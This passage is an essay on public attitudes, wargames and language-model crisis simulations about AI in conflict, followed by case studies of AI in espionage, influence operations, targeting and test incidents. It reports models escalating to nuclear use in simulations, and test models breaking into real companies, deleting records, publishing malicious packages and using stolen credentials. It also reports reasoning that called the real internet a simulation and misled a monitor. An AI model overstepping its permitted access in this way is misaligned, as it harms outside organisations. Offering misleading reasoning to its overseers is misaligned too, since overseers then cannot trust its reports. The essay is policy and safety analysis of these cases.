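None of these experiments tests an attack run by AI. Allison and colleagues mention weapons with AI targeting as a subject for later work. The closest older study is Michael Horowitz's *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), which tested American attitudes to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. People opposed these weapons less when they read that other countries were developing them or that they would protect American troops. The study covered weapons that the respondents' own country might build, so it doesn't show how people would react to being attacked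 by one.

Until someone runs the experiment, the safest guess is that people would judge an AI-run attack by the nearest familiar category. A break-in by AI agents would look like hacking, the method people tolerate most, and a drone that picks its own targets would probably look like a conventional weapon. AI would make these attacks more powerful without adding any stigma. A limit on the amount of AI or the amount of damage would help little, because people don't see a natural dividing point in severity. A ban on a recognisable kind of act has a better chance, and the clearest candidate is an AI system launching a nuclear weapon, since nuclear use drew the strongest aversion in the surveys. A rule against attacking power grids is less promising than it looked in theory, at least as far as the public is concerned, because Kreps and Schneider's respondents were more forgiving when the attack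 on a power plant was a hack.

Categories can change, though, and a similar survey in 1945 would have found hardly any nuclear taboo. Names help to change them. Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer (2023), in *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*, point out that calling a cyberattack terrorism lets governments use heavy counterterrorism powers and makes the public feel more threatened.

The missing experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could describe the same attack on a power plant to all respondents, varying whether human hackers or AI agents carried it out and whether the accused government admits it, denies it or blames a malfunction. If people reacted the same way to hackers and agents, they would not yet be treating AI as a separate category of weapon. If blaming a malfunction calmed people as much as Iran's denial did, governments would have an excuse that is even harder to disprove,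 because the victim could prove where the attack came from without knowing whether anyone had ordered it.

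## Wargames with human players and crisis simulations with language models

Survey respondents judge a finished proposal alone in a few minutes, while wargame players must decide for themselves what to do in a crisis, usually in teams and with limited time. Some researchers now run wargames as experiments, repeating the same game with one detail changed at random. Others have replaced the players with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to see whether an AI adviser would keep to the same limits as people.

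### A way into the enemy's nuclear network

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested the old fear that a government might fire its nuclear weapons first, while it still can, if it thinks an enemy can disable its nuclear command networks by hacking.

The wargame had 580 players, most of them American and more than half with at least fifteen years of professional experience. They formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first crisis, an equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region. In the second, more dangerous crisis, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

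The researchers randomly decided whether a team had an "exploit", a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command network, and whether the neighbour had one against the team. They described both exploits in nearly the same words, as likely to work, able to stop the victim from launching for an unknown length of time, and fairly hard to trace.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
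|---|---|---|
| Has an exploit, not vulnerable | 41% | 21% |
| Has an exploit, vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| No exploit, vulnerable | 28% | 0% |
| No exploit, not vulnerable | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 9 percent did, and all of them had an exploit. Being vulnerable to hacking did not make teams strike first, and many players said it made them more cautious. Only about nine teams used nuclear weapons, so the percentages for each group are rough. But half of the teams had an exploit, and if it had made no difference, the chance that all nine would have had one is about 1 in 500.

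The danger came from overconfidence. In the second crisis, more than 80 percent of the teams with an exploit used it, and over 30 percent of those without one wrote one into their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear weapons, 39 relied on hacking, and 19 of those combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes.

Some teams that were vulnerable to hacking planned to let junior commanders or automated systems launch nuclear weapons, so that a hack could not prevent retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate for a successful hack of its command network as well as for a nuclear attack. Under that order, hacking the network, which many players considered a mild step, would have started a nuclear war.

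Players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and one team called doing so "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first." They showed no such reluctance about attacking the networks that control the weapons. In September, American and Chinese experts each proposed limits on AI attacks against nuclear command systems. The game suggests that such limits would be hard to keep in a crisis, when governments would most want to break them. If AI makes flaws in these networks easier to find, more governments will be in the position of the overconfident teams.

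The researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be, so the game probably overstates how often governments would attack such networks. Schneider had earlier reviewed official American wargames from 2011 to 2016, in which players used offensive hacking only after conventional strikes had begun and worried that hacking would raise the risk of nuclear war.

There is also evidence that hacking can give leaders a way out of a crisis. *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), written by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano for the Atlantic Council, reports a crisis simulation with 3,000 adults in the United States, Russia and Israel. Participants chose how one invented nuclear power should respond to a rival in a territorial dispute. Jensen and Valeriano varied whether a cyberattack had started the crisis and whether participants could reply by hacking.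 They concluded that people tended to avoid military force when they had cyber options, even in countries with more aggressive attitudes. Their dataset of cyber incidents also shows few severe replies.

The participants were members of the public answering individually, so this is closer to survey evidence than to a game with experts. The result can also be reconciled with the cabinet game, because hacking may replace force in an ordinary dispute but prepare the way for force when the target is a nuclear command network and an invasion has begun.

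### Losing a drone or losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, looked for a firebreak between destroying a machine and killing people. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team thirty minutes to plan a response in a scenario where a hostile state had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft near territory that it disputed with an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed drone, and three read that it had carried a crew of four, all of whom died.

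All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams suggested measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or flying further from the border. With only seven teams, a few unusually aggressive players could have affected the result. But if three teams would have recommended strikes whichever scenario they read, the chance that those were the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. Six of the seven teams worried about unwanted escalation, so at least two of the three that proposed strikes did so despite that worry.

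Real events show a similar pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American drone in 2019, Donald Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone."

Jensen and Valeriano cite the downing of the same Russian jet as a case in which Moscow responded with cyberattacks and economic threats instead of military force. The accounts differ partly because Russia bombed Turkey's allies rather than Turkey. Researchers can disagree about whether a state escalated even when they agree on most of what it did.

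The presence of a crew is a promising basis for a limit because an aircraft either has people aboard or it doesn't, and both sides will usually find out. As AI takes over more flying and sailing, more clashes should involve uncrewed craft and draw milder responses. But a rival that expects a mild response may shoot down one drone after another, and governments may send drones on missions they would consider too risky for pilots. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated losses could eventually bring a harsher response, though his game tested only a single loss.

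### When a game and a survey disagree

The main question in the debate over small, accurate warheads is whether having them makes nuclear use more likely. Reddie and Goldblum (2023) studied this question in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, using an online game and a survey.

In the game SIGNAL, three players ran rival countries for five rounds and competed for towns, resources and territory. Two of the three had nuclear weapons. In 209 games, those two had only large warheads, which each destroyed six spaces on the map. In another 216 games, they also had small warheads that destroyed one space, and weapons that disabled infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Each of the 208 survey respondents was assigned one of these two arsenals and asked to recommend responses to a rival's new military base, a cyberattack and a nuclear threat. The percentages below are calculated from the study's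 regression estimates.

| | Large warheads only | Smaller weapons added |
|---|---|---|
| Games with nuclear use | 73% | 73% |
| Survey respondents who recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% |

The smaller weapons almost doubled support for nuclear use in the survey but made no difference in the game. Part of the increase in the survey may have come from its design, since respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked and the smaller weapons gave them more nuclear options to choose from. When respondents ranked their recommendations, about 9 percent of those with only large warheads put nuclear use first, compared with 15 percent of those who also had smaller weapons, a difference that could be due to chance.

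The game had its own distortion because players knew when it would end and could strike in the last round without fear of a reply. Excluding that round, nuclear use was about 61 percent when players had only large warheads and 66 percent when they also had smaller weapons, but this difference could also be due to chance. In both the game and the survey, people seemed to use the smaller weapons partly in place of large ones, although only the survey showed this clearly.

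The two methods may measure different stages of a decision. In a real crisis, advisers draw up a list of options before a leader chooses. The survey shows what people would put on that list, while the game shows what they do when an opponent can retaliate.

### Where language models stop

Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models lead invented nations through simulated conflicts. Most of the models escalated, sometimes without warning, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. Developers have since replaced those models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

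*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three later models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In 21 games, they played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on Cold War rivals. Each turn, both models announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement. They chose from thirty actions adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one to imitate an accident.

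In 95 percent of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning a limited strike on a military target. In 76 percent, at least one side reached the point of threatening a strategic attack on cities. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it chose. Claude never chose it. Payne concludes that the models treated "total annihilation" as the critical threshold, whereas under the nuclear taboo it is first use.

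The 95 percent figure is probably too high because it counts every type of move at or above the level of tactical use, including two that are only threats. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if these came from three separate games in which nobody later used one, nuclear use would still have occurred in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent.

Eight of the thirty actions available to the models were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. Their most conciliatory move was to return to their starting positions, which they did in about 7 percent of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike at any level, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

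GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The crises with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the storyline.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) found much less nuclear use. Two experts on international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models from American and Chinese developers recommended what a named country should do, choosing from a fixed list. The researchers asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In answers about escalation, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time and nuclear threats 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model.

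The two studies' results differ less than they appear to. In Payne's games, the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include nuclear use. A model that almost always avoids nuclear weapons in a single answer could therefore still use them fairly often in long crises. This explains only part of the gap, because Payne's figure would still be far above 47 percent after the correction for threats.

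### Why the benchmark has tiers

Jensen and colleagues rank the five possible answers only in tiers, with no escalation first, then threatening or using conventional force, then threatening or using nuclear force. They do not claim that a conventional attack is milder than a nuclear threat.

Their two main sources differ on that point. Kahn put conventional war below nuclear threats on his ladder. The Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which political scientists use to compare conflicts, ranks threats below displays of force and displays below attacks, so it puts a nuclear alert below a conventional clash. As with the grid intrusion and the chip cut-off, the order depends on whether the planner ranks actions by the harm they do or by the weapon involved.

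The benchmark's main measure therefore depends only on whether an answer involves nuclear weapons. Scoring the answers from 1 to 5 would have required choosing one of the two rankings, and that choice might have changed the order of the models. A benchmark for AI power would have no category as distinct as nuclear weapons to use in this way.

### How much comes from the game

We can't learn much just from the share of games that end in nuclear use. Human teams used nuclear weapons in 9 percent of Schneider's more dangerous crises, while people playing SIGNAL used them in 73 percent of games. SIGNAL players were anonymous, worked alone and were trying to get the best score. Schneider's teams had to agree on a plan, and one player reported being "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. Payne's 95 percent looks much less shocking next to SIGNAL's 73 percent than next to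 eighty years of non-use.

Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. A threat against cities counted for much less until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so the scoring gave the models a reason to use one. The scoring did not penalise civilian deaths.

The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, they told models that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they said that backing down would make allies defect. In a third, they said that the nuclear taboo "exists for good reason" and then told the model to consider all options. Claude justified pressing its advantage by citing a line in its instructions that the opportunity might not come again.

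These incentives might explain why the models used tactical weapons, but not why Claude never chose all-out war. That action also gained territory, and it ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. GPT-5.2 also stopped short of it, even when it was about to lose. The models were willing to use tactical weapons but held back from all-out war even though their incentives favoured it. This pattern is better evidence for Payne's claim about where the models draw the line than his headline percentages. Nobody has put human experts through the same game, so we don't know whether they would have stopped earlier.

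Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that human players who face no consequences may take risks that a real leader would refuse. Players may also act more responsibly than usual because colleagues are watching. Schelling, who designed games for the American government, thought people became so absorbed that they saw a scenario as "either real or as one that could be real". The teams in Schneider's and Lin-Greenberg's games did not face a live opponent, so the games show first reactions better than they show how a crisis escalates.

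The most reliable results are therefore differences between versions of the same game, such as one with a drone and one with a crewed aircraft, or one with a deadline and one without. With language models, even these comparisons need many repetitions. When a model answered each of the benchmark's escalation questions five times, all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

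Small changes to the question also affect the models' answers. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy. For example, a quarter of the answers the researchers examined for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and the possibility of a strategic strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and by about 4 for GPT-5.2.

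Neither study can describe the AI systems in use now. The three companies whose models Payne tested have all released newer ones, and a military would add its own instructions, documents and tools. The studies are better evidence that such tendencies can exist and vary between models than of how any particular system would behave.

### An adviser with a different line

Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, as having said in some form that humans will control nuclear use, which is a looser test than a formal promise. Such statements cover who makes the decision but not what options that person sees. If an AI system helps write the list of options and treats a nuclear threat as an ordinary step, a president could keep every promise about human control and still face more nuclear options than a human staff would have offered. The SIGNAL survey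 and the survey in which a smaller strike seemed "like a bargain" both suggest that adding options can raise support for nuclear use.

Because a model's answers can be inconsistent, an officer who already favours a nuclear threat could repeat a question until the model recommends one, then present the answer as independent advice. The risk is greater if a government also gives launch authority to automated systems out of fear of hacking, as some of Schneider's teams did, because there might then be no one to review the recommendation.

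An AI adviser could also make nuclear use less likely. Claude never recommended it in the benchmark, and human advisers have often proposed limited nuclear strikes, as Schelling did over Berlin in 1961. Without expert answers to the same questions, we can't tell whether the models suggest nuclear threats more readily than human staff would. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting those answers next.

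To find out whether an AI adviser changes decisions, researchers could repeat the cabinet game and give half of the teams an AI system to help with their plans. Suppose 9 percent of teams without it use nuclear weapons. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling to 18 percent, the researchers would need about 440 teams, 220 in each half, which is nearly four times as many as Schneider and colleagues had. They would need fewer if they counted the teams that discuss a nuclear option, because that happens more often. They could also compare two AI advisers, one of which treats any nuclear use as a last resort, to test whether it matters where the adviser's line is.

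Even a clear result from a game would not show whether AI advice changes real decisions. That evidence would have to come from military staffs that keep the options the AI system first drafted, the list that reached the commander and the final choice. If forceful options from AI drafts survived more often than those from human drafts in similar cases, the AI would probably be influencing decisions. If officers routinely removed them, human restraint would still be working. Few outsiders will see such records, but a legislature's intelligence committee could require the military to keep them and inspect them in secret.

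## Observed use: AI in espionage, influence operations and war

Armed forces keep most of their use of AI advice secret, but some operations by people or AI systems against outsiders have become public. For each one, we can ask how it reached its target, whether the target could see it, who was blamed, if anyone, and how soon, whether anyone said it had crossed a line, and what happened next.

### A spy campaign that an AI company caught

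In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude Code did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work.

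People still chose the targets and approved the serious steps, including the move from reconnaissance to breaking in and the choice of what to steal. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Sisson proposes that only humans should start AI-enabled attacks on vital networks, but that rule would not rule out an attack on a power grid in which people and AI divided the work this way.

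Anthropic detected the campaign because it could see what the hackers were asking its model to do. In the repeated game, this kind of monitoring raises the chance that a violation sets off an alarm. But hackers can avoid it by downloading a model and running it on their own machines, where no company sees the requests.

Anthropic published its accusation on 13 November, about two months after noticing the hackers. It had "high confidence" in the attribution but did not name the targets or explain how it had identified the group, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). The next day Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said he was not familiar with the details and rejected "groundless accusations", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*.

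The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify at a hearing in December. In a witness statement, Hansen (2025) of Google described how Google attacks its own Gemini models to find weak points. There is no public sign that the United States punished China. Officials seem to have treated the campaign as ordinary spying done faster, and the survey evidence suggests the public would too.

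The practice continued after the accusation, and by May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing "industrial-scale" use of AI by hostile hackers.

### A bot farm with invented Americans

In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two web domains and searched 968 accounts on X belonging to a Russian bot farm. According to the department, an editor at the Russian state broadcaster RT began work on the software in 2022. The next year an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up an organisation to use it, with the Kremlin's approval and money. The software used AI to create fake users, many of them supposedly American, who posted in support of Russia's war in Ukraine. American, Canadian and Dutch agencies issued a joint public warning about the software.

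Readers could see the posts but not who was behind them, and the public accusation came about two years after the work began. The Justice Department said the Russians had broken sanctions and money-laundering laws by paying for American domain names. Those laws don't address deceiving voters, so a network that avoided American suppliers might have done the same thing without breaking them.

X suspended the accounts. RT's press office responded with a joke, saying that farming was a beloved pastime for millions of Russians. If Moscow felt at all bound by a norm against such campaigns, the natural reply would have been a denial or an excuse. It is unclear how much the bots achieved, since 968 accounts are very few on a network with hundreds of millions of users.

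### Software that helps choose targets

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* on Lavender, an Israeli system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war and that the army knew it was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If both figures are right, the list included about 3,700 people with a loose link to armed groups or none. The sources also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike.

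The army denied using AI to identify militants and said such systems only helped analysts, who had to check each target themselves. Its defence was therefore about procedure, like the defence of American precision bombing in the 1940s. People on the ground cannot tell whether a strike followed 20 seconds of checking or 20 hours.

Two days after the article appeared, UN Secretary-General António Guterres objected to the role of AI itself, saying that life-and-death decisions should not be left to "the cold calculation of algorithms". UN human rights experts soon made a similar objection. But the most serious legal response to the war did not depend on AI. That November, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, and the grounds it announced included starvation and attacks on civilians.

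The United States has been more open about its use of AI. An official at US Central Command told Bloomberg in early 2024 that machine learning had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools sifted data in seconds while humans made the final decisions on what to shoot. This openness suggests that the officers did not expect to be condemned for using AI.

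In Ukraine, both sides use AI and copy each other. Some drones can lock onto a target that a pilot has chosen and finish the flight after jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the hit rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone that could pick its own targets.

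Because the gain is so large, neither army has much reason to give up the technology. In September 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky asked the UN for global rules on AI in weapons and called them as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. His forces kept expanding their use of AI, as did Russia's.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models broke into real organisations during tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from an invented target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

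- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the invented one, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it worked out that they were real.
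- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026.

Anthropic found the first three incidents in July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar case of its own. The earliest of the three dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two victims the company reached had not noticed anything. Its search of about 141,000 test runs missed the January case, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator investigating the incidents. Anthropic had the complete logs but took about seven months to learn what its model had done in that case.

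Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report that the model also altered the victim's internal systems. Google's Gemini models broke into three companies in May, but Google confirmed this only in September, after a newspaper reported it. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, as saying the company had not disclosed the case because "the model acted appropriately". Gemini took no information, apparently because it recognised that it was in the wrong systems.

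One contractor, Irregular, set up the tests behind the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to three separate failures. Better isolation should prevent most repeats, but if it fails again, the models may still behave badly. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer Claude models did so in roughly 30 percent.

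A government can also cause such an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A foreign victim could have traced the test to the British state.

### How it looked to the target

OpenAI's case is the only one in which the victim publicly described the break-in before anyone had explained it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, found that an intruder had stolen credentials and moved through the company's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, called the intruder an "agentic attacker". The company reported the break-in to law enforcement.

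Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. It then knew what the intruder had done, but not whose agent it was or which model was running it. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test and searched Hugging Face for the answers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. The two companies' accounts of how the agent got in still did not match, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

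Delangue had good reasons to accept the explanation, since the companies work in the same industry and country and OpenAI had come forward on its own. A Chinese ministry that found the same intruder during a crisis over Taiwan would have had neither reassurance, and five days would be a long wait. The new US-China incident channel could shorten the wait only if the developer had already noticed what its model was doing.

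Giving a rival government the agent's records would help less than it seems. Anthropic had every record and still changed its account. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning described the real internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that it should not have relied on those statements. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now describes the behavior as biased reasoning and recklessness. One of its automated monitors would have missed the case because it accepted the model's reasoning. A rival government, reading the same records with more suspicion and less time, could easily conclude that the simulation claims were a cover story.

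### Regulators step in

American officials mostly asked for information and better testing. Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and the White House invited the leading companies to discuss a voluntary testing framework. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called "misconfigurations" unacceptable when the stakes are so high and asked for federal testing standards and a duty to disclose.

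Since 2 August, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against the developers of the most powerful models. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Euronews first reported this in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisation in the EU.

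The Commission says it is "currently assessing" replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal investigations could open in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. The Act's exemption for research is an obstacle, because the break-ins happened during tests. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of that research.

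The Commission has treated the break-ins as a company's failure to control its product, and nobody in Brussels has called them an American attack. This approach avoids the hardest question in attribution, because a regulator can hold the developer responsible without knowing whether anybody meant to break in. It works only on companies with something to lose in the regulator's market, so it would not work on an intelligence agency.

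### The cases side by side

| Case | Channel | Could the target see it? | Who was named, and when | Who said a line had been crossed? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spy campaign, 2025 | Intrusion | Unknown; the AI company saw it | A Chinese state-backed group, after two months | Anthropic called it an escalation | Closed accounts, a Chinese denial, a US hearing |
| Russian bot farm, 2022–2024 | Influence | The posts, but not their author | RT staff and an FSB officer, after about two years | US officials, citing sanctions and money-laundering law | Seized domains, suspended accounts |
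| Israeli targeting in Gaza | Force | The strikes, but not the software's part | Israel, within months | The UN Secretary-General and UN experts | Israeli denials |
| AI-guided drones in Ukraine | Force | The drones, but seldom who was steering | Both armies, fairly openly | Zelensky asked for rules | Imitation |
| OpenAI test, July 2026 | Accidental intrusion | Yes | OpenAI, five days after the victim's report | US state and EU officials raised concerns | Requests for documents, possible EU case |
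| Anthropic tests, 2026 | Accidental intrusion | The two victims first reached had not noticed | Anthropic, by its own account, after up to seven months | Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned | METR investigation, possible EU case |
| Meta test, 2026 | Accidental intrusion | Unknown | Meta, which confirmed it in August | A US senator's office | Calls for testing standards |
| Google tests, May 2026 | Accidental intrusion | Unknown | Google, after four months and a press report | Google said its model had acted properly | Little so far |

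The sample is small and skewed. It leaves out operations that stayed secret, and the accusations of spying and covert influence come from American companies and agencies, which have more reason to publish what China and Russia do than what their own government does. According to California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence arm, wrote after catching criminals with an AI-built hacking tool that "state actors with significant resources probably are too", which is a reasonable guess.

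No victim in the six peacetime cases is known to have retaliated, but this is very weak evidence about norms. Some victims didn't know that anything had happened, and many were companies, whose only lawful ways to hit back are to sue or complain. Even if the cases were independent and every victim had been able to respond, six cases without retaliation would rule out only a chance of retaliation above about 39 percent per case.

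### Is a line forming?

Repeated protests against the same kind of act would be a better sign, and three kinds of act are candidates. The first is distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. In September, the FBI and two other American agencies officially accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai of it and said the Chinese government probably knew. China rejected the accusation the next day (AP 2026).

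So far this is one side's complaint about its losses. Distillation is a normal technique inside AI companies, and a developer collecting answers can look like any other heavy customer. Like the 2015 pledge on commercial spying, the objection is weak because it depends on who gains from an otherwise ordinary act.

Autonomous weapons have drawn wider protest. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on them. Russia voted against, and the United States joined the opponents a year later. The states in favour mostly don't lead in the technology. The vote also doesn't cover the practice in Gaza that Guterres protested, because a human approved each strike there, however brief the review.

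The break-ins during tests are the most promising candidate for a bright line. Officials in Europe and the United States objected to the same kind of act within a few months, and OpenAI and Anthropic both came forward before the press had named them. The rule that nobody may enter another organisation's computers without permission is old and clear. Holding a developer responsible for what its model did, even if nobody ordered it, would be new. Google said nothing until September, which shows that the companies don't yet agree on a duty to report. The dispute over the research exemption will decide whether European law already contains such a duty.
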